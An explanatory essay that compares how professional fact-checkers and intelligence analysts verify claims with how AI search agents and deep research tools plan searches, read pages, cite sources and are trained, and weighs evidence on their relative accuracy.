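# Do AI search agents verify claims as professional investigators do?

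## How investigators verify claims and how search agents work

A search agent is an AI system that decides what to search for on the web, which pages to open and when to stop, and then writes an answer. Given a large question, it can write a deep research report, which is a long document with citations, based on many searches. People ask for these reports on markets, medical questions, new laws and whole scientific literatures. The reports look like the work of a competent analyst, with headings, figures and a link after most statements.

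Professional investigators do most of their checking before the report is finished. A fact-checker who telephoned a second witness and one who copied a sentence from the first search result can end up with the same footnote. A reader can therefore see that a cited source exists, but not whether anyone asked where that source got its information. If no one did, the reader has more to check again. Some people hold that agents already match professional checking, others that agents cite without verifying, and others that the job needs a verifier, meaning a separate model, program or person that checks claims once a draft exists. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of what the professionals do and where in an agent's run the same checks could happen.

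### Five practices of professional checking

Newsrooms, intelligence agencies and war-crimes investigators have written rules for handling evidence. The rules share five practices, though no rulebook gives all five equal weight.

Corroboration is support for a claim from another source that did not get it from the first. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires fact-checking organisations that sign up to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) to check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. For example, *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teacher tenure that lawyers filed in 2012 in the name of nine school students, cost more than a million dollars to bring, but news reports often left out who paid. In *Lateral Reading*, a study of how different kinds of expert judge websites, Wineburg and McGrew (2017)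 watched a professional fact-checker try to find out. She found the name of David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, on Wikipedia, then searched for it in a *Washington Post* article and found it there too.

Two pages are not always independent sources, however. If a Wikipedia editor took Welch's name from the *Post*, the second page added nothing to the first. Sources are independent when their knowledge of a claim does not come from one another or from a shared origin. When they are not independent, the result can be circular reporting, in which several outlets repeat one original claim until it looks confirmed. According to *AJP-2*, NATO's intelligence doctrine, this can happen without any dishonesty when many intermediate agencies re-transmit one source's report. Wineburg and McGrew gave full marks to anyone who found Welch in one well-established outlet and one additional source,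 without requiring the two to be independent. This probably does no harm when the question is who paid a legal bill, but a lack of independence may be the whole problem when the claim is a casualty figure or a leaked memo.

Investigators trace a claim to its primary source to establish its provenance, meaning where a claim, document or image first came from and how it reached the reader. In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that a fourth-grade history textbook, *Our Virginia*, told children that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. The author said she had done her research on the internet, and her sources included a Sons of Confederate Veterans site. The claim read like any other fact on a web page, but the Confederate records contradict it. Wineburg and McGrew, retelling the case, note that the only document in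 those records on drafting Black soldiers is an order issued seventeen days before Lee's surrender in April 1865. Jackson had died in May 1863, nearly two years before the order.

American intelligence agencies have a rule against this kind of borrowing. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that gives the information in usable form. The original is harder to identify for online video and photographs. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the United Nations human rights office's guide to using online material as evidence of international crimes, advises investigators to refer to the "first copy found online" rather than the first copy online, because someone may have deleted the original or shared the file in private messages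 before it appeared in public.

A primary document does not always contain the answer. One historian in the Stanford study went straight to the *Vergara* court papers, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three of his five minutes reading a legal brief that never mentioned Welch.

The third practice is to grade the source separately from the information. Intelligence services do this with a two-part code that many call the Admiralty scale. In the version that NATO uses, the grades amount to this:

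| Letter: how far to trust the source | Number: how far to believe the information |
|---|---|
| A: wholly reliable | 1: other sources confirm it |
| B: reliable most of the time | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: may be true |
| D: usually not to be relied on | 4: in doubt |
| E: not reliable | 5: unlikely to be true |
| F: no basis for judging the source | 6: no basis for judging the information |

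A report that an analyst judges probably true, from a source with a good record, gets B2. The analyst chooses the letter for the source and the number for the report separately, because excellent sources are sometimes wrong and poor ones sometimes right. F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know enough to judge. An anonymous post about an event that nobody else has described is F6, which is a reason to find out more, while E5 would be a reason to drop it. NATO also asks the analyst to consider the source's access to the information, so a technician's account of what a weapon can do carries more weight than that of a casual observer outside the factory fence, even if both are equally honest.

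Journalists express the same judgment in words instead of codes. In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press news agency calls for describing an unnamed source as specifically as possible and, where it matters, giving the source's motive for talking. The US directive calls this kind of description a source descriptor, a short account of a source's access, expertise, possible bias and anything else that affects its quality. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement that tells the reader which sources matter most to the conclusions and which corroborate or conflict with each other. An ordinary hyperlink doesn't describe a source's quality, its importance to the conclusions or whether other sources agree with it.

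Testing rival explanations guards against a different error, settling on the first account that fits. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires "analysis of alternatives", which means setting out and assessing other plausible hypotheses and naming the signs that would make one more or less likely. This can be very quick. A fact-checker in the Stanford study landed on the website of the American College of Pediatricians and wondered aloud whether it was the main American pediatricians' organisation or a splinter group. The two would differ in membership, history and reputation, so a single search can settle the question. The College broke away from the American Academy of Pediatrics in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Outside estimates put its membership between 200 and 500, compared with the Academy's 64,000.

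The same standards distinguish the likelihood of an event from confidence in a judgment, which depends on the evidence behind it. Each likelihood term has a numerical band, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 5 to 20 per cent for "very unlikely". ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Fixed bands also make it possible to measure calibration, the match between how confident a person or system claims to be and how often it is right. An analyst is overconfident if far fewer than 55 per cent of the events they call likely happen.

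The last step is a check by a second person before publication. Suppose a reporter learns of a decision from "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions", one of AP's sample descriptions of a source. Under AP's rules in January 2009, even a reporter who fully believed the official needed a news manager's approval before sending the story. The material also had to pass tests of whether it was fact or opinion, whether it was available on the record, and whether the official was in a position to know, which are hard for someone eager to publish to apply well. The *Berkeley Protocol* recommends peer review of data, analysis and findings where confidentiality allows.

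Much public fact-checking examines claims already in circulation, so it comes too late to prevent their publication. The *Post* caught the *Our Virginia* error only after the book was out, and any review the publisher had done did not stop it.

A reviewer can check only the evidence that the original investigator kept. Because web pages change and disappear, ODNI has agencies keep a record of any dynamic online source for at least a year. The *Berkeley Protocol*'s minimum for court evidence is the page's address, its source code and a dated capture of the full page. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers services that run on artificial intelligence.

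### Lateral reading and click restraint

Wineburg and McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, recorded what people did in practice rather than what rulebooks prescribe. They sat next to 10 historians with doctorates, 10 fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates as each worked through six tasks on live websites in about 45 minutes. Participants thought aloud and could open any page. The paper reports three of the tasks in detail.

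In the first task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare two articles on bullying, one from the large Academy and one from the breakaway College. A correct and specific description of a site earned two points. For the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged a perfect 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians would not choose, and 60 per cent of the students picked the College.

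The groups differed in how soon they left the College's page. The fact-checkers left after 32 seconds on average to find out what others said about the organisation before trusting it, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew named lateral reading. One checker left after eight seconds and read about the College elsewhere. When he came back more than a minute later, he recognised that the article's advice to schools, to single out no group for protection, was a coded objection to programmes for gay students. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Most historians and students read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its logo, layout, .org address and scientific look.

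Seven of the ten historians also commented on the article's references, and most of them saw the list as a reason for trust. "I can trust this site", one said after looking at the footnotes. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, and the others were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group. The list had no bearing on whether the article's argument about bullying was sound, yet it reassured most of these historians, who examine documents for a living. Citations in a forty-page report written by a machine may reassure readers in the same way.

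The second task used minimumwage.com, a site that calls itself a project of a nonprofit research body, the Employment Policies Institute. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, compared with six historians and 40 per cent of the students. One checker spent six seconds on the article and three on the institute's home page. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results, and opened a page that called it a front group and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited and seen no sign of an office. Then she followed that page's citation to a radio story about the visit. The paper calls this corroboration, but it is closer to tracing, since both pages rest on the same reporter's visit. Tracing was arguably the right step, because it showed her that a named journalist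 had checked the address in person.

On the third task, the *Vergara* legal bill, the fact-checkers were the slowest group, averaging 2 minutes 8 seconds against 1 minute 42 seconds for the students. They took longer because they were more careful in choosing sources. One student searched for the case, opened a site that a teachers' union had built to fight the lawsuit, saw Welch's name, and stopped. The checker who went to Wikipedia and the *Post* found the same name, but before clicking on anything she spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page. She skipped the top three results, which all belonged to Welch's own organisation, and the union's site as well. Wineburg and McGrew use the term "click restraint" for reading the addresses and snippets on a results page, and considering who is behind them, before opening any result. On a scale from 0 to 4 that rewarded good sources and a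 second confirmation, the fact-checkers averaged 3.6, the historians 2.4 and the students 2.3.

Forty-five people is a small sample, and two of the historians behaved much like fact-checkers, so a different ten historians might have narrowed the gap. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample". The choice of sites matters more, because at least two of the tasks depended on noticing a sponsor or an agenda that a visitor could miss, and leaving the page helps with exactly that. The strict time limits also favoured people who check facts under time pressure. The study is good evidence of how fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source, but much weaker evidence of how they would check a document with two hundred separate claims. It later appeared in *Teachers College Record* as *Lateral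 Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist then at Washington State University Vancouver, had been developing a way to teach habits of this kind since early 2017. In *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, Caulfield (2019) named the method SIFT, which stands for Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage of the claim, and Trace whatever the page quotes or shows to its original context. He adds that lateral reading underlies at least two of the four moves.

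*SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019), a fuller account published a month later, explains each move through everyday cases. Stopping means asking whether one knows the site before reading on, and pausing again when a search has wandered from its purpose. Investigating the source takes about sixty seconds. Someone watching a video on the benefits of milk, for example, should know whether the dairy industry made it. Finding better coverage is useful when the reader cares about the claim rather than the particular page. If a koala charity announces that koalas are extinct, it may be quickest to ignore the charity and see what the best available sources report. Tracing is for material that has lost its context, such as a clip that begins halfway through a fight or a medical claim that cites a paper whose findings may be different.

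Caulfield suggests matching the amount of checking to the reader's purpose. Someone about to share an article probably only needs to know that the publication is reputable, while someone doing deep research may want to trace individual claims and verify each one independently. This distinction is easy to miss with search agents, because their reports are called "deep research" however much checking went into them.

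People can learn the method, at least for a while. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who took a civics course built on the moves with 94 who took the ordinary version from the same instructors. After the course, the trained students were more likely to leave the page they were checking and to judge its trustworthiness correctly. Caulfield co-wrote the study. The final test came only weeks after the lessons, so it is unknown whether the habit lasts.

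### What a search agent does, step by step

Before search agents reached the public, fact-checkers doubted that software could do their whole job. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations between December 2021 and February 2022, then surveyed 24 across Europe. They describe an understaffed profession that was wary of full automation, mainly because parts of the work, such as judging a source's credibility, seemed to need a human. The tools discussed at the time handled single stages, for example finding claims worth checking or matching a new claim to an old fact-check.

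Later products handled the whole process, from question to written answer. Google added Deep Research to its Gemini assistant in December 2024, and OpenAI released a product with the same name in February 2025. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 test tasks for such systems, describes deep research as searching and synthesising hundreds of live web sources into a report with citations. Current products accept a question, often ask the user to clarify it or approve a plan, work for some minutes or longer, run code when a calculation requires it, and return a document with many links.

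A search agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. The model cannot open a web page by itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues. Each such action, such as running a search or opening a page, is a tool call. The full record of an agent's steps on one task is its trajectory. A typical agent would handle the *Vergara* question roughly as follows.

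The model begins with a plan, usually a short list of sub-questions such as what the case was, who the lawyers were, and who paid them. Nothing requires the plan to include other types of questions, such as who would gain from a particular answer. If the plan leaves out rival explanations, later searches will find them only by luck.

The model writes a query based on its plan, and the software sends it to a search engine. The query's wording affects the results as much as it does when a person searches. One of the Stanford historians searched for minimumwage.com by typing the name as separate words, and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

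The search engine returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, the few lines of text under each result. An agent can practice click restraint at this point, because it has the same material that the fact-checker studied for 20 seconds and can read all of it almost at once. To do what the fact-checker did, the model has to weigh who published each page as well as whether the snippet seems to answer the question. If it considers only the snippet, it repeats what the student did with the union's website.

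The software then fetches each page the agent opens, usually strips it down to plain text, and may cut it short. This mostly removes the handsome logo and clean layout that persuaded the students, which is a small advantage, but it keeps the abstract, the author's medical degree and the list of references that persuaded the historians. To read laterally at this stage, the agent would run an extra search about the publisher before using anything from the page.

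A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long task, the agent therefore condenses what it has read into notes, and it can easily lose track of where a claim came from. For example, a page may state that, according to a press release from Students Matter, the lawsuit had broad support among parents. The agent's note may contain only "lawsuit had broad parental support" and the page's web address. The agent then cannot trace the claim to the press release unless it opens the page again.

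After each result, the model either makes another tool call or starts writing the answer. Some systems limit time, cost or the number of calls, but within those limits stopping is up to the model. It can stop when it has found an answer, or continue until it has confirmed that answer. In the *Vergara* task, the student stopped after finding an answer, while the fact-checker went on to confirm hers by opening one more page and searching it for Welch's name.

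The model then writes the report from both its notes and what it learned in training, because it cannot cleanly separate the two. For example, a sentence about California's tenure law may come from a page the agent opened an hour earlier or from the model's training data.

The last step is adding citations. In some designs the model writes a source marker as it composes each sentence. In others a separate pass goes through the finished draft and looks for a page to match each statement, so it can cite a page that agrees with a sentence but wasn't its source. Researchers measure citation support, the share of cited claims that the cited page backs. This test is necessary but limited, because the cited page may itself be wrong. The textbook's sentence about Jackson's Black battalions would have passed if it had linked to a website that made the same claim.

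### Teams of agents, and training on the final answer

Wang and colleagues sort the systems they tested into two broad types. In a single-agent system, one model makes every decision about tools. Many of these systems follow a pattern called ReAct (reasoning and acting), in which the model writes a line of reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result and reasons again. A multi-agent system divides the work among roles in a workflow its designers set in advance. For example, a planner splits up the question, researchers take the parts, often in parallel, and a writer assembles their findings.

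Splitting the work among several agents lets a system read far more than one context window would hold, but the agent that writes the report may see only the researcher agents' summaries. If two researchers read news stories that both derive from one press release, the writer receives two notes that agree. Unless each note records where its story came from, this agreement looks like corroboration. Wang and colleagues considered it still unclear whether multi-agent systems bring consistent gains.

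They also write that deep research closely mirrors human work in "iteratively seeking, validating, and integrating evidence". Seeking and integrating have obvious places in the loop, but validating has no step of its own, and none of the roles the paper lists is a checker's. The model validates evidence only if it happens to spend tool calls on it. After testing 17 systems, they concluded that most acted mainly as information collectors and struggled to produce well-reasoned reports. Stronger models have since replaced those 2025 systems, so the finding is better evidence that the design leaves validation optional than of what today's agents do.

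Whether a model uses tool calls to check claims depends a good deal on its training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour of the better attempts more probable. The simplest version for search uses questions with short, known answers, and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. If the model tries one question eight times and gets it right twice, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt then scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The update makes every step in a successful attempt more likely in proportion to that 0.75, whether or not the step helped produce the answer.

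A reward based only on the final answer would give both people in the *Vergara* task a 1, because both answered "David Welch". On Wineburg and McGrew's scale, the student who took the name from a partisan site would earn 1 point out of 4, and the checker who confirmed it in the *Post* would earn all 4. If the developer also penalizes each extra tool call, the checker's method would earn a lower reward than the student's.

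Outcome rewards can encourage checking more than this example suggests. If the first page an agent finds is often wrong, agents that confirm their answers will be right more often, so training will favour confirming even if developers don't reward it directly. The strength of this effect depends on how often hasty answers to the training questions are wrong. They may hardly ever be wrong on a puzzle with one obscure solution, but they will be wrong every time on a question where most of the web repeats the same mistake. Open-ended reports have no single correct answer to match, so developers have to reward something else, typically the score that another model gives against a list of criteria. Checking then raises the score only if the criteria include it.

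For each professional practice, the table below lists the part of the loop where an agent would have to carry it out and the trace it would leave in the trajectory.

| Practice | What the professional does | Agent step that would have to perform it | What the trajectory would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration by independent sources | Finds a further source that did not get the claim from the first | Querying again after an answer turns up; taking notes; deciding to stop | A search made after the claim was already in hand, and a note of where each page got it |
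| Tracing to the primary source | Follows the claim back to the document, data or witness it began with | Opening pages; attaching citations | The original opened and cited in place of a retelling |
| Grading source and information separately | Rates the source's record and access, then rates the claim on its own merits | Reading snippets; opening pages; taking notes | A search about the publisher, and two separate judgments in the notes |
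| Testing rival explanations | Names other accounts that would fit and looks for evidence to separate them | Planning; querying | Queries whose results could have overturned the leading answer |
| Check by a second person | Has someone other than the author approve the work before release | None in the basic loop; it would fall between writing and delivery | A review by a separate model or person with access to the sources, and changes that followed from it |

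## The view that agents already match professional checking

Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT method for checking claims by hand, now thinks software should do most of that work. In November 2026 he collected 82 new photos from X and ran a fact-checking agent he had built on them overnight. He went through all 82 checks and, in *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), called them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". Tests in which AI products scored as well as professionals also support this view, as does research on how often professionals are wrong.

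### An overnight run on 82 photos

Some of the photos were authentic, some were fake, and some were authentic but falsely captioned. Caulfield had spent about a month building the agent, after eight years of work on automated fact-checkers, and had tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. Many of its checks relied on earlier fact-checks, because the photo was a variation on an old fake or a picture someone had debunked ten years before. Caulfield considers this normal, since human fact-checkers also spend much of their time finding and linking old work. Still, the people who did those earlier checks deserve some of the credit for the agent's success.

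Other photos needed new evidence. One showed a boy and a girl in a shop, holding copies of the video game *San Andreas*. According to the post, they were the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez in 2004, and a second picture showed them recreating the outing in 2026. The shop picture came from an AI image generator and carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies such images. Caulfield's software could not read the watermark, so the agent had to look for other evidence.

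The agent traced the pair of pictures to an earlier post, from 19 November. It then found a report of a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, which puts their first meeting around 2009. The children are holding the PlayStation 2 version of the game, but the best evidence was the green Xbox copies on the shelf behind the boy. The agent found an announcement from Rockstar, the game's publisher, that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops on 7 June 2005. It concluded that the 2004 shopping trip was fabricated, noted that the distorted lettering on the boxes suggested AI, and reported that the maker was unknown.

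This is good work by the standards of professional checking. The interview and the release date are independent sources, since neither Gomez nor Rockstar got the information from the other, and the date comes from the company itself. The Xbox copies alone might not satisfy a strict editor, because shops sometimes display empty boxes for games that are not out yet. Together with the interview and the lettering, they nearly settle the matter, and the watermark, which the agent never saw, confirms the answer.

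Two more of the published checks are impressive. For a picture of the actor John Cena in a red floral dress, the agent found the original, a press photograph from a Melbourne film set that *PerthNow* published in February 2023. In it, Cena was wearing a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent matched the two pictures by the paper in his hand, a truck's tail light, a white car and the pattern on a wall. The other check was of a picture showing someone fastening John F. Kennedy's back brace, in a post which said that the brace had killed him. Although the picture had an AI watermark, the agent reported that Kennedy did wear a brace, citing an auction house's photograph of him in one, and that, according to a published review of his medical records, its role in his death is disputed. An analyst who grades a source separately from its information would do much the same.

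Caulfield describes the results as unedited and unguided, although he ran the watermark check on a couple of photos by hand, including the Kennedy one. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising "a largely batched, AI-driven process". He also expects the profession to thrive, and says of the agent's output, "It requires human validation, but it saves hours". His claim is therefore narrower than his title, because he thinks the agent can match or beat a professional at the research, but a person still does the check before publication.

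The evidence for even this narrower claim is thin. Caulfield built and tuned the agent, judged its results himself and chose which to print. He published no error rate. All three examples above are fakes or altered pictures, so they show little about how the agent treated the authentic photos in the batch. An agent good at finding reasons to doubt a picture might doubt too many real ones.

AI checkers have made this kind of mistake in public. X lets users attach Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post once enough other users rate them helpful, and since July 2025 it has accepted notes from automated accounts. In October 2025 a draft AI note wrongly said that MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, according to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) in the journalism magazine CJR. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator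 Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Even so, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Raters therefore found many AI notes helpful, but this is weaker evidence than a test of whether the notes were correct.

### Tests against lawyers and fact-checkers

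Companies that sell AI research products also say their products are ready for professional work. Alexi (2025), a legal research company, announced that an outside benchmark had confirmed its "advantages in accuracy, authoritative citations, speed, and reliability" and established its product as "enterprise-ready". The benchmark was *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. *VLAIR* is the most detailed comparison of such products with working professionals.

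Several large American law firms supplied 200 questions on US law, with model answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the cited sources 40 per cent, and clarity and readiness to share the other 10 per cent.

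The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69. All four beat the lawyers on each of the three criteria. The result is less favourable to Alexi than its announcement implies, because Counsel Stack scored highest on every criterion, and ChatGPT was as accurate as the average legal product, at 80 per cent. The legal products led ChatGPT more clearly on sources, by an average of six points.

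The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer required context or judgment. They also scored zero less often. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks because their shorter answers left out some elements of the reference answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the lawyers' brevity, which some clients would welcome.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products won on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won on others by an average of 9. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. If the products led by 31 points on three-quarters of the questions and trailed by 9 on the rest, they would be about 21 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was between 5 and 9, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

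The test was easier than legal practice in some ways. Each question specified the jurisdiction to search, and nobody asked follow-up questions. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. In an earlier test, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), research tools from two of the absent companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. However, Vals AI believes that none of the three legal products had yet added deep research when it collected the answers, so current products may well score higher.

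An average score also gives little weight to rare, serious failures. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, cites a public database that by November 2026 listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so the count doesn't give an error rate. But it suggests why a court might prefer a lawyer who writes an incomplete answer over a product that occasionally invents a precedent.

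The nearest equivalent for fact-checking is a test on claims less than 24 hours old. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 such claims. Caulfield's agent often looked up someone else's verdict, which a system can seldom do for claims this recent. Arya and colleagues' system, RealTiCheck, searches the web for news about a claim, has a language model judge whether each article supports it, and marks the claim as supported if a large enough share of the evidence does.

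They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of the system's "supported" verdicts that the fact-checkers agreed with and the share of the fact-checkers' "supported" verdicts that the system reproduced. A perfect match scores 1. RealTiCheck scored 0.83 with its threshold set at 25 per cent of the evidence, and 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. This is close agreement for claims that are only hours old. However, the test treated the fact-checkers' verdicts as correct, so no system could have beaten them. To tell whether RealTiCheck matches a professional, we would need to compare its score with how well a single fact-checker's verdicts match those of the others.

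Results on older claims are harder to interpret. A few months after ChatGPT's release, the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact tested the free version on 40 claims. Its staff concluded in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* that AI was not yet reliable, partly because the model lacked current information. Web search has since removed much of that problem. In *Althea* (2026), a study of an AI-assisted checking tool, ChatGPT running GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on all ten claims, while the AI search engine Perplexity missed two.

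Ten claims are too few to prove much. A tool that is right three times in four would get all ten right about one time in eighteen. Google Search results pointed to the correct verdict on eight of the ten, as many as Perplexity did, which suggests that most of the answers were easy to find.

### How often professionals are wrong

An agent can make mistakes and still match professionals, because professionals make mistakes too. Caulfield's *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* gives an example from PolitiFact, whose staff reviewed Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. They reported that it appeared to wrongly state that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony, and wrote that medicine had come first in recent years.

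Caulfield wanted to use the mistake as a teaching example, so he investigated it with Deep Background, a 3,500-word set of instructions he runs on a commercial language model. Deep Background's answer was that Grokipedia was right. He then ran a second round, which tests the first answer against objections, and found the likely cause of the confusion. The Nobel institutions announce the medicine prize first but present the physics prize first at the ceremony. Caulfield confirmed the ceremony's order from the official programme and a video of the event. PolitiFact then checked with the Nobel Foundation's staff and updated its article.

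This is stronger evidence than the 82 photos, because the organisation that made the error confirmed it. But it is a single case, and Caulfield steered the tool through several rounds and did the final checks himself. The free version of Google's AI Mode made the same mistake as PolitiFact, while the paid version got the answer right, so whether AI matches professionals can depend on which version of a product someone uses.

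A general comparison requires knowing how often professionals are wrong, and the best evidence comes from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers checked medical authors' claims against the sources they cited. Across about 32,000 quotations, 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way. About half of the errors were major, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. In one case an author stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

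The rate has not improved since this research began in the 1980s, even though most of the papers had been through peer review. The rate is also rough. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put it at 25.4 per cent, but some studies counted references rather than individual quotations. Once the two researchers estimated the missing quotation counts, the same older studies gave 17.0 per cent. Results also vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a rate from 5 to 46 per cent.

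This is the fairest human figure to compare with an agent's citation support, because both measure whether a cited source backs the claim. But both must be scored by the same rules. Many of the medical studies count citing a review article for another paper's finding as an error, even if the finding is correct. Most people who score an agent's citations would probably accept such a citation, which would make the agent look better than the doctors.

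Other AI error rates are similar but measure something different. *GauntletScore* reports that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent on a test by the company Vectara, in which a model summarises a document it is given. These rates are the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement. If each summary contains ten statements, a rate of 10 per cent could mean that only one statement in a hundred is wrong. The 16.9 per cent for medical papers is a share of individual quotations, so the similar figures are not evidence that models and doctors are about equally careful.

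Newspapers have a longer record of checking their own accuracy. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley began sending published stories to the people named in them and asking what was wrong. Scott Maier repeated this with 14 American newspapers in a 2005 study, and 3,287 sources replied. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that these sources found factual errors in 48 per cent of the American stories, compared with 60 per cent in a later Swiss survey. The most common errors in the American papers were misquotations (21 per cent of stories) and wrong headlines (15 per cent). Porlezza and Russ-Mohl note that Maier's figure rises from 48 to 61 per cent if it includes subjective errors, such as misleading emphasis.

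Newspapers corrected few of these errors. Slate described work by Maier in which sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, but newspapers corrected only 23 of the stories.

The closest AI figure comes from *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models with web search on 3,135 questions about politics and current events. The share of answers with at least one false claim ranged from 8.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 42.9 per cent for Grok 4.3. All four models did better than the American newspapers, and GPT-5.5 did far better. These were the leading models of May 2026, and several companies have released stronger ones since.

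The two figures have the same form but come from different judges. The newspapers' judges were the stories' own sources, who had been there and could spot a misquotation or a wrong job title that appears nowhere else. Sources also call things errors that reporters would defend, which probably pushes the newspaper figure up. NewsBench used an AI judge that checks claims against the web, so the judge will tend to miss errors that also appear there. It also wrongly rejects some claims that human experts accept. And the reporters had gathered new facts by talking to people, whereas the models mostly restated what others had already published. The comparison is evidence that newspaper stories contain errors, but it can't show that a model would make fewer errors than a reporter on the same assignment.

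Studies of agreement between fact-checkers measure something different, and their results at first seem to contradict each other. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared ratings of 749 claims that both PolitiFact and another American organisation, Snopes, had checked. The two gave identical ratings to 69.6 per cent. Among the other 228, the study found only one real conflict. Most of the differences came from the rating scales, the choice of emphasis or small differences in the claims themselves. For example, Snopes rated as false a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

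Agreement is much lower when researchers give several people the same material to rate. In a 2021 study in *Science Advances*, Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers rate 207 articles, and all three agreed on only 49.3 per cent of them, according to The Patriot Post's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024), an article on a partisan conservative site. Their agreement score was 0.38, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts whom Wilde and colleagues recruited scored 0.39 on a similar scale when judging whether individual claims were true. Most of their disagreements were about how strict to be. For example, experts might differ on how many states must have expressed an opinion of the UN Security Council before someone can write that "most states" hold it.

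Two fact-checkers who disagree may both have the facts right, so none of these numbers is an error rate. They matter because researchers often use fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key when testing AI. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models struggled to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. That test would also mark Snopes wrong for calling the pay-rise claim false.

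The analysis of competing hypotheses, a formal way of testing rival explanations, is one of the best-known methods intelligence analysts use to avoid error, but it has done poorly in trials. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well they fit, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the result. Suppose one hypothesis gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins, with a total of −1 against −2, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly fit the first.

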